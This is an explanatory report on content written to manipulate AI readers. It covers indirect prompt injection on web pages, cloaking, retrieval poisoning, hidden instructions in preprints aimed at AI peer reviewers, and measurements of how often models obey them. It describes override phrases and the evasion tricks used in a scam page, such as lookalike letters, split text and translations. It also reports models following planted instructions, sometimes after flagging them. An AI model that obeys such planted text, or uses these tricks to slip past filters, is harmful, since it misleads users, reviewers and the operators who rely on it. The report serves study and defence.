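# Content written to manipulate AI readers: prompt injection, search optimisation for language models, and fabricated provenance

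## How AI systems read outside content, and how authors can exploit it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and at first mostly read text their users typed. Search engines, email programs, hiring software and shopping assistants now use the same models to read web pages, messages, CVs and product listings, most of it written by strangers. An *AI reader* is any system that uses a language model to read outside content and produce an answer, judgement or action from it. *Untrusted content* is text or images that reach the model from someone other than its user or its operator (whoever runs the system).

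Some authors write text to influence the AI systems that read it. A seller wants the model to recommend a product, an applicant wants it to approve a CV, and a thief wants it to reveal a password. Usually they can reach the model only through the text it reads, so their options depend on how the system retrieves that text and uses it in an answer.

### From a question to an answer

When a user asks a chatbot a question, the system will probably not search the web for the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the results and may then send narrower queries. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT turns a researcher's question about new cancer drugs aimed at the protein CCR8 into a query about CCR8 drug development, then searches for one particular compound and a conference. Google's guide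 for website owners describes a similar step called query fan-out, in which a model writes several related queries at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. A page can therefore reach the model by ranking well for a query that the user never typed.

Next the system opens some of the results. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, Claude chooses which pages to fetch, and Anthropic's servers return the full text, including text extracted from PDFs. Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results, because a model that could compose its own addresses could leak private data in them. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model processes). A newer version lets Claude write code that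 removes irrelevant parts of a page before the rest reaches the model.

Converting a page to text discards its appearance. Visitors cannot see white letters on a white background, or a sentence that the page's code places beyond the edge of the screen, but both can survive in the extracted text. Agents that operate a browser can read a page in more ways. Google lists screenshots, the DOM (the browser's internal outline of everything on the page) and the accessibility tree, a version of that outline for the screen readers that blind people use. An author can put words in the DOM or the accessibility tree that sighted visitors will not notice.

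Finally, the system joins the operator's standing instructions, the woman's question, the fetched pages and the model's output so far into one sequence of tokens. Three average pages add about 7,500 tokens written by strangers, compared with perhaps twenty in her question. The model uses this sequence to produce an answer with citations or take an action. ChatGPT, for instance, can look up available restaurant tables and, if the user allows it, fill in the name and email address on the booking form.

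### Instructions and data in one sequence

The weakness of this arrangement became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to ignore the task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. A day later, the software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name *prompt injection* in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The term now covers any text in untrusted content that a model follows as an instruction.

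Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that exploits SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the username separately so that the database never treats the username as a command. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one input for instructions and another for data. One of OpenAI's models already had two such inputs, and prompt injection still worked on it. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought the two-input solution would be extremely difficult,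 perhaps impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

In those first examples the attacker typed directly into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker can instead plant instructions in a page, file or message that the model later reads on behalf of an unsuspecting user. They called this *indirect* prompt injection. The attacker can post the text on a public page and push that page up the search rankings, send it in an email, or hide it in an image. The researchers also tested the attack on a real product, the Microsoft Edge sidebar, where Bing Chat could read the open page. Instructions on the page steered the chatbot even though the user could not see them. These were demonstrations, and later surveys of live pages measured how common planted instructions are.

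Nobody has built the equivalent of a parameterised query for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A database engine handles commands and stored values by different routes, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and an instruction in a web page enters that prediction in the same way as an instruction from the user.

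Developers mark each part of the sequence with role tags that attribute it to the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool such as web search. The model is meant to use text with a tool tag as information and never obey it, but it has to learn to do this. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to prioritise instructions from the system, the developer, the user and tools, in that order. The ranking is therefore a learned behaviour that training can strengthen but no separate mechanism enforces.

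In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much models rely on wording rather than role tags to assign roles to text. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state at each token and estimate which role the model is assigning to it. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so the probes could distinguish the roles only by the tags' effect on the model's internal state. They then tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening, processed by the open model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average for "this is my reasoning". Without any tags, they scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the score should have been near zero, but it was again 85%. The wording of the passages determined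 which role the model assigned, and the tags made almost no difference.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, so the evidence doesn't rest on one conversation with one small model. The pattern also predicts behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probes showed the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they showed the most. A separate test suggests that planted text gains authority largely by sounding like a source that has it. When the researchers rephrased text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

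### Three kinds of reader and three aims

What an author can gain depends on the AI reader's job. A *gatekeeper* decides what to accept or reject. David C gives the example of an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. An *answer engine* is a search service in which a language model retrieves pages and writes one answer from them. Greshake and colleagues described such a model as a "vulnerable, easy-to-manipulate, intermediate layer" between users and information, and an author who manipulates it can influence what users believe. An *agent* can send messages, run code and spend money. An attacker who controls an agent can use its permissions, and David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

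Real products combine these jobs. A shopping agent, for example, has to compare items before it buys one. A *filtering agent* is an AI reader that decides for a person or an institution what to let through, rank, summarise or discard. The term covers both the recruiter's screening tool and the personal filters some people propose for everything an individual reads.

Authors can try to manipulate a model in three ways. They can *command* it, which is prompt injection, *persuade* it with wording and emphasis that sway its judgement without giving orders, or *deceive* it about a source. *Provenance* is where a piece of content comes from: who made it, when, how, and what was changed. *Fabricated provenance* is a false origin, such as an invented outlet, author, study, citation or signature, meant to win trust.

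Take an invented dehumidifier, the Brackwell 20, whose seller tries all three on one product page. The page has a line, invisible to shoppers, that tells AI systems how to treat the product. Its visible text calls the machine the industry standard. It also quotes a test report from an institute that does not exist. Where an attempt works, the results might look like this:

| | Gatekeeper: a marketplace's model that screens new listings | Answer engine: a user asks for the best dehumidifier for a cellar | Agent: a user tells it to buy one |
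|---|---|---|---|
| **Command** (hidden line) | Approves the listing without applying the marketplace's rules | Puts the Brackwell first and leaves out a rival | Orders the Brackwell, or sends the buyer's address to the seller |
| **Persuade** (sales language) | Rates the listing above what its specifications support | Repeats "industry standard" as if it were common opinion | Picks it over a cheaper machine with the same specifications |
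| **Deceive** (invented institute) | Accepts the report as proof of electrical safety | Cites the institute as independent evidence | Decides that it meets the buyer's demand for a tested product |

A model that could perfectly tell instructions from data would stop everything in the top row but nothing in the other two. When sales language works, the model has correctly treated the page as information but given it too much weight. Such persuasion is hard to police because honest sellers also praise their products. Much of *generative engine optimisation* (GEO), the shaping of content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it, is persuasion of this kind, and some of it is just clear writing.

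Nothing on the page can show that the institute is invented, so the model has to check other sources. The seller can undermine this safeguard too by creating a website for the institute or posting a few remarks in *user-generated content*, meaning pages to which the public can add text, such as forum threads, reviews and wikis. A model that searches for confirmation then finds the seller's own words. Placing false or promotional text where an AI reader will fetch it as evidence is called *retrieval poisoning*.

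### The six classes of "AI Agent Traps"

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the broadest classification of these attacks. It sorts hostile content into six classes by the part of an agent's operation that the content targets. Four of the classes concern a single agent, and they fit the three aims fairly well.

*Content injection* targets an agent's perception by exploiting the gap between what a person sees and what a machine parses. It can use hidden text, instructions encoded in images, or a server that recognises an AI visitor and sends it a different page. *Behavioural control* targets the agent's actions, with explicit orders to drop safety rules, send out private data or start further agents under the attacker's direction. Both are ways of commanding the model, but the first class describes how the order gets in and the second describes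 what it makes the agent do. The Brackwell's hidden line could therefore belong to both, and Franklin and colleagues accept that their classes overlap.

*Semantic manipulation* targets reasoning, mostly through persuasion such as loaded phrasing, an authoritative tone and framing. It also includes disguised commands, such as harmful instructions presented as a security exercise to get them past a second model that checks the first. *Cognitive state* traps target memory and learning. In the central case, someone plants a false statement in documents the agent consults, and the agent later repeats it as fact. This usually involves deceiving the model about a source, and the damage can outlast the session and reach other users. Franklin and colleagues cite work in which a handful of carefully made documents in a large knowledge base controlled the answers to chosen questions.

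The other two classes describe the attack's final target, and any of the three aims could be a means of reaching it. *Systemic* traps affect many agents at once. A false financial report, for example, might make thousands of similar trading agents sell together. *Human-in-the-loop* traps use the agent against the person supervising it, perhaps by making it produce summaries so technical and harmless-looking that a tired reviewer approves them.

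The evidence is uneven. The paper describes these last two classes as more theoretical and the targeting of human overseers as largely unexplored. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both can be true, because a proof of concept shows that an attack can work once, under conditions the researchers chose, but not how often it would work against a product in use.

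### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, which is either the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of test scenarios in which the attacker achieves it within a stated number of attempts. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. The researchers chose these sites because users can edit much of their content. Planted text diverted the agents in 25% of tasks on average across six models, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, and small changes to the attack often doubled the rate.

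An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. Franklin and colleagues cite the WASP benchmark, in which simple injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal far less often. The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 2% success rate per attempt, an attacker who can send a hundred emails has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

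That formula assumes an attacker who learns nothing from failure. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and changes the attack until it works. Ye and colleagues explain why a model that does well in tests can still fail against such an attacker. A model may resist a planted instruction because it recognises that the text came from a web page, in which case rewording the instruction should not help. Or it may resist because the instruction resembles attacks from its training, in which case a new phrasing can get past it. Both kinds of model score equally well on a fixed set of test attacks.

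## Instructions planted on public web pages

Anyone who runs a website can put instructions for AI readers on it. Until 2026, the evidence that people did so was mostly demonstrations and single examples. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named web servers, usually one website each) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After checking the matches, they counted 15,387 instances of prompt injection on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

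Most text that matches such phrases is harmless, so Khodayari and colleagues had to check their matches. When Google ran a similar search, its raw matches came mainly from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues reviewed matches in the body of pages by hand. They labelled groups of similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser and went through the remainder one at a time. They accepted without review any match in a response header, a technical field that a server sends ahead of a page, and these matches make up 51% of the instances.

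### How common they are

Only the Common Crawl part of this collection can be used to calculate a rate. Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages, and its October 2025 snapshot contained 9,676 pages with planted instructions, about 8 per million URLs. The other instances come from searches for further examples on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Those searches don't show how many pages have no planted instructions.

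At 8 per million pages, an AI reader that opened a thousand random pages a day would encounter a planted instruction about once every four months. But AI readers don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest rates among domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. Rates were also higher for job-listing, shopping and web-hosting sites, even among some popular ones. An answer engine that favours well-known pages will probably encounter fewer than 8 per million, and an agent that applies for jobs will probably encounter more.

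The researchers call their figure a lower bound, because a keyword search finds only the phrases on its list. It misses most instructions in other languages, unusual wordings, disguised spellings and text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media. Only the unreviewed headers could make the count too high.

Much of what the search found is copied. The 15,387 instances use only 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the instances. The most common template appears 3,504 times. Many of the instructions are also old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. Instructions in a page's visible or concealed text don't last as long, and about a third of them were gone when the researchers checked again in January 2026.

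### Who plants them, and why

In 78% of cases the instruction was part of the site's own content. Another 20% sat on pages that people publish on someone else's platform, and only 1.4% came from user interactions such as comments. The typical author is therefore the site's owner, and strangers who plant text on other people's pages are rare in this collection. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by objective:

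| Objective | Instances | Hosts | What a typical instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, or one word repeated millions of times |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on the page and no reuse of its contents |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale phrase in a form or job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Some new task in place of the current one |
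| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | A positive review, or a citation as the authoritative source |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | The operator's standing instructions, or secret keys |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several objectives. The researchers count disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. The first row has 1,864 hosts and the second has 1,795, but there are only 2,042 hosts in all, so at least 1,617 must appear in both. One instruction, for example, tells the model to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains an AI on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author is trying to spoil the data for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk.

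Instructions planted to identify bots are more clearly defensive. An employer can check whether a person wrote an application by hiding a line in the job advertisement that asks AI assistants to begin with a set phrase. Human applicants never see the line, so the phrase shows that an AI wrote the application. Other sites use the same method in sign-up forms and forums. A smaller group of pages are honeypots, which ask an agent to reveal itself by contacting a particular address. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a researcher's own website, where invisible text asked visiting agents to contact a logging address and give their names.

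"Attack" is an awkward word for many of these instructions. One page in the collection contains an instruction to output the word "cabbage" five million times, which Khodayari and colleagues classify as disruption, one of their offensive categories. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts the same instruction in its lowest severity class, for authors whose intent is "playful, protective or non-malicious". The report also opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, which is itself an instruction to a model in text the model's user did not write.

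The distinction matters less to the user. The same planted line reaches both a company harvesting training data and a student's assistant summarising one article, and an assistant that obeys it will return nonsense to the student. In both cases the model has failed by taking orders from a page. But ignoring every such line would lose useful information, because some of them state what the owner permits. A well-designed AI reader would treat "do not train on this content" as information about the owner's wishes and pass it to whoever decides on training. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that site owners need a better way to express those wishes, because they doubt that the current standard, robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid, is enough.

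Reputation manipulation is the objective closest to the Brackwell seller's. Its 1,521 instances include 1,040 that promote a product or other content and 502 that demand a positive review. Another 542 tell the model to cite the page as an authority, but these come from just two hosts, so counts of instances can exaggerate how many people are involved.

### Where the text sits

About 70% of the instructions are in places that a browser never displays. Response headers contain the most, and most of these headers have invented names such as X-AI or X-LLM. Other instructions are in comments (notes for programmers in a page's code), metadata (such as the description that a messaging app shows when someone shares a link) and structured data (a machine-readable summary of the page for search engines).

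Other authors put the instruction in the ordinary text of the page and conceal it by making it white on white, placing it off-screen, covering it with another element or shrinking it. White-on-white text is an old trick for influencing search engines, and *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it has now turned up in a US court filing. Of the instructions in ordinary page text that remained in January 2026, 92% were invisible to visitors.

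Hiding an instruction from people doesn't guarantee that it reaches a model. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. The program that converted the page to text dropped two, one in a comment and one in an image description, but kept the other four as ordinary sentences. Visitors would see that the service cost £52 a year, while the text given to the model also included, a few lines after the price, a request to tell the user it was free.

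An author can avoid this concealment by *cloaking*, in which a server sends AI visitors a different page from the one people get. The server picks a version by reading the user-agent field, which is normally included in each request and identifies the browser or bot. SiteGuarding's *Researchers uncover critical vulnerability allowing manipulation of AI browsers* describes the method using OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser as an example. A user who opens the same address to check an answer will see a normal page, and an investigator may too.

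Nobody has a good count of cloaked pages. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Common Crawl would miss any page that a server shows only to particular agents. The nearest evidence comes from *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study by Andrews (2026) for the security company Signals Corps. She found 139 sites whose responses recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified it as one. These sites can already tell AI bots from other visitors, as cloaking requires. Site owners have other reasons to do that, such as limiting traffic, so the finding shows that cloaking would be easy but not how often it happens.

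### Whether models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to these pages. They drew 100 different instructions from the collection, each with a page containing it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read all the outputs and counted an injection as successful if the model followed the planted instruction instead of the request for a summary.

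| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot, a structured outline of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, the code plus the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text did worst: they followed the planted instructions in 24 of 300 runs (8%). This group consisted of three models with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the instructions in plain text. The models tested included GPT-5.4 but not later models, whose resistance to adaptive attackers other researchers have measured.

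The researchers attribute the differences to structure, which helps a model recognise a planted instruction. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is in a comment or that the page's styling makes it invisible, both signs that it may have been planted. Plain text presents the sentence in the same way as everything around it, as Saxton's bin page shows.

Part of the gap arose because full HTML code is much longer than plain text, and many runs failed when the page exceeded the amount of text the model could take in. These failures are not evidence that the model resisted the instructions. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text. This correction is incomplete, however, because the small models failed most often and were also the easiest to fool.

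The snapshot makes a fairer comparison because few runs failed. But a snapshot is built from the page as it appears on screen, so it may omit some of the hidden text, which the model would then never have had to judge. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but for someone building an AI reader, both favour giving the model a structured view of the page that is short enough for it to handle.

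Headers also complicate the comparison, because only the raw response includes them. In the other three forms, the model could not have read an instruction in a header. Any such instructions among the 100 make the rates for those forms lower than they would be if only instructions in text the model read were counted.

The two closed-source models pointed out the planted text in 25% of their runs, and the small models did so in 5%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German. A warning in the output is therefore weak evidence that the rest is sound.

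Together, the two measurements suggest that planted instructions are a modest problem for simple summaries. A service that read a billion random pages as plain text would encounter about 8,000 planted instructions and follow roughly 300, most of which would produce gibberish or a joke. This is a rough estimate, because the test gave rare instructions the same weight as those found on thousands of pages.

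A summary is also the least dangerous output an AI reader can produce. Andrews tested agents instead, running three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The models found her planted headers and by default did not act on them. But they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, which in effect gave the site authority they would otherwise have refused it.

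### Malicious pages in the field

Google's April 2026 report looked specifically for malicious instructions. Its analysts searched several Common Crawl snapshots for known phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and some helpful guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never stops loading.

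The malicious cases were mostly crude. A few pages contained instructions for an agent to reveal private data, and others contained instructions to delete its user's files. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed and saw no significant use of the stronger methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious instances rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't give the counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or thousands.

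In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it, apparently aimed at a gatekeeper model of the kind that screens advertisements before they run.

The 24 attempts make much the same demand in forms chosen to get past different safeguards, and the scammer needs only one to work. Invisible styling hides the demand from human moderators. Lookalike letters from other alphabets defeat filters that search for exact words. Some versions are split across several parts of the page, so a scanner that checks each part separately misses them, but a model reads the parts together. Another version appears only after a delay, when a quick scan may have finished. Others are translated into languages such as Russian and Hebrew, in case a filter works only in English.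 Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an advertisement checker in use.

Unit 42's other examples include a fake betting site that presents itself to AI systems as the only trusted source, and two pages that tell agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 found that plain visible text was the most common delivery method, at 38%, whereas only 236 of the 15,387 instances collected by Khodayari and colleagues were verifiably visible. One reason for the difference is that Unit 42's list of methods doesn't include response headers. Another is that a security company's detections aren't a representative sample of the web and probably contain more fraud than an archive does.

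Two other security companies have reported attempts to get money through AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page, found by Forcepoint, with a complete PayPal transaction written out for any agent able to make payments. Forcepoint also saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Neither article establishes that an agent paid.

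The latest count, by Andrews in October 2026, covered the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September snapshot. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header addressed to AI systems, more than 90% just pointed to another resource, most often a file called llms.txt that describes the site for language models. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps ran a companion scan of the llms.txt files on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two.

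Thirty sites is far fewer than the roughly 1,640 hosts on which Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in headers. Andrews read a smaller sample, used no equivalent of Censys or Shodan, and sorted the headers by the type of request they contained, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline. Her results do show how common it has become for sites to address AI visitors openly, without trying to override anything.

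### What a keyword search cannot find

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found try to replace the model's current task, and that subtle persuasion is rare. That result is hard to interpret because they searched for phrases about ignoring instructions, which can miss subtler persuasion. If the Brackwell 20 had a real product page, the search might catch its hidden line, but it would miss the claim to be the industry standard and the report from an invented institute, because neither contains an instruction.

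The same bias affects the tests of obedience, because the phrases a survey finds most easily are also the most likely to resemble attacks from a model's training. The 3.9% figure measures how often models follow crude instructions that authors wrote once and left in place for any machine to read. An adaptive attacker with a particular target has little reason to leave a successful wording on a public page, where a crawler can archive it, because an email or a cloaked page would reach only the target. Web surveys also omit documents that people submit directly to an AI reader, such as job applications and the scientific papers in which some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

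## Hidden instructions to AI peer reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences send each submitted paper to a few other researchers, who comment on it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Some of these reviewers now ask a chatbot to write the review. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that some authors had anticipated this by hiding instructions to AI tools in their papers. Nikkei found such instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers that researchers post publicly before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. Most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny type, and typically asked for a positive review with no criticism.

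The same month, Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for such phrases and found them in 18 papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained instructions for most of the review, with four strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the papers had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin calls 18 a lower bound, because an author can hide the text in a confidential submission and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

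A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei that the text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use chatbots, so in theory the text would affect only reviewers who broke the rules. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions all favoured the author, whereas a trap needs only to expose the use of a chatbot, for example by making it review a different paper. A reviewer whose chatbot produces an enthusiastic review has no reason to suspect anything, and the author cannot tell that review from a sincere one. Some authors do set real traps. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found a preprint with hidden text that asked AI reviewers to include a particular two-word phrase, so that the authors could recognise their reviews.

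A KAIST professor who co-wrote another of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it did not tolerate the practice and promised guidelines. The National University of Singapore also called it an inappropriate use of AI, according to The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025).

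On 11 July, ICML added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* page classing hidden text meant to win a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models. It compared this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to accept bribes. ICML found such text in a handful of papers it had already accepted. With the conference about a week away, it judged rejection too severe and reported the authors to its board instead. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, also classes hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 rules, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

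### Why authors target gatekeepers

Someone who plants an instruction on a web page rarely knows which AI system will read it or what the user will ask. A researcher who hides one in a paper knows that the user will ask for a review, and conferences publish their criteria and rating scales. The researcher also controls the whole document, and a single decision determines whether the attempt succeeds. Before submitting, the researcher can test different wordings on the chatbots that reviewers are likely to use, so it takes little effort to become an adaptive attacker.

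Heavy workloads give reviewers a strong motive to use those chatbots. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. Li and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review, often against the rules.

Job applicants are in a similar position, because a recruiter's model screens their CVs against criteria in the job advertisement. News media reported white text in CVs in 2023, two years before the preprint affair. Murray later found "numerous" CVs with hidden instructions, almost all of them to recommend the candidate. A few seemed intended to disrupt the screening, including one to write a story about Shrek and Donkey. It is unclear how common such CVs are or how often the instructions work. Most CVs are private, so a search like Lin's can find only those that applicants have posted online.

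### How far hidden text moves scores

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, asked ten models to review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed every paper three times: unchanged, with an opening sentence that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and with a sentence that did the opposite. Keuper inserted these sentences directly into the extracted text, so the test measured only whether models obey them, not whether hidden text reaches the models.

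GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 54% of the unchanged papers, 100% with the positive sentence and none with the negative one. In the original human reviews, 43% of ratings favoured acceptance. The positive sentence could raise other models' acceptance rates only slightly because they were already high. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94% of the unchanged papers, although its instructions said that ICLR accepts fewer than 25%. The negative sentence is therefore the better test of whether hidden instructions can control a review, and it reduced acceptance to zero in five of the ten models.

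Neither planted sentence had much effect on three open models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. More than half of these models' ratings were numbers not on ICLR's scale, so the sentences may have failed because the models follow instructions poorly in general.

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, imitated a hurried reviewer by uploading PDFs to ChatGPT by hand and asking for a review, using wording collected from four researchers. They tested 26 papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o gave the unchanged papers an average of 7.93 out of 10, and the more effective of two hidden requests raised this to 9.79. In a smaller test on two papers, the best request raised the score from OpenAI's o3 from 6.40 to 9.39, but the score from Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 7.23 to 8.19.

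These requests included fake versions of the role tags that mark a user's message. To test whether the fake tags mattered, Collu and colleagues removed them from a different hidden request for GPT-4o to swap certain letters in its review. The success rate fell from 90% to zero on one paper and from 95% to 5% on the other. With the tags in place, the model apparently mistook the hidden text for part of the reviewer's own message, the kind of confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

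The instructions in the real preprints had no such tags. When Collu and colleagues tested five of these instructions on GPT-4o, scores did not measurably change. Some of the authors Nikkei exposed may therefore have gained nothing from reviewers who used that model.

Li and colleagues found that very similar wording worked well on other models. They tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. A special font showed people a harmless notice, while the underlying characters spelled out a request for a positive review. For each model, they counted how many of the papers it had scored below 8 out of 10 reached 8 or more once they added the instruction. The ranges below cover three conferences.

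| Model | Release | Papers scored below 8 at first | Of these, share raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 28–70% | 26–94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 53–100% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 13–44% | 63–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 88–97% | 0.3–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 14–48% | 63–71% |

The newest model in the test was among the easiest to manipulate, so newer models are not necessarily more resistant. GPT-5.4 scores papers more harshly than the Gemini models do, which probably makes it less likely to give an 8. Harsher scoring can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 raised its score at all for only 7–13% of the papers, compared with 73–74% for Gemini 3 Flash.

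The difference from Collu's result probably has more than one cause. The models differ, and GPT-4o already gave the two papers in that test scores of about 8, which left little room for an increase.

The table shows the effect of one standard instruction placed at the top of a paper. Moving it to the end raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate on one conference's papers to 87%, and changing the wording had an even larger effect. An author who tries different placements and wordings could therefore exceed these figures. The reviewer's request also matters, since hidden text had no effect in Lin's test when the user asked for a critical review.

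### Conferences set their own traps

ICML's 2025 statement allowed hidden text meant to detect AI use, and in 2026 the conference added such text to every submission. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). ICML had assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy was assigned to the first.

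For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model to include both in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the submitted review would usually contain the phrases.

The random draw protects honest reviewers. Ordinary AI detectors look for a style typical of chatbots, so they can repeatedly flag someone who naturally writes that way. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the method ICML adapted, which avoids this problem by choosing the phrases without reference to how anyone writes. If an honest review contains *k* phrases from the list, the chance that it contains both of the paper's phrases is about (*k*/170,000)². For ten phrases, that is roughly 1 in 290 million.

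A conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, so even rare errors can add up. ICML therefore calculated the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review by anyone under the ban, and put it at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

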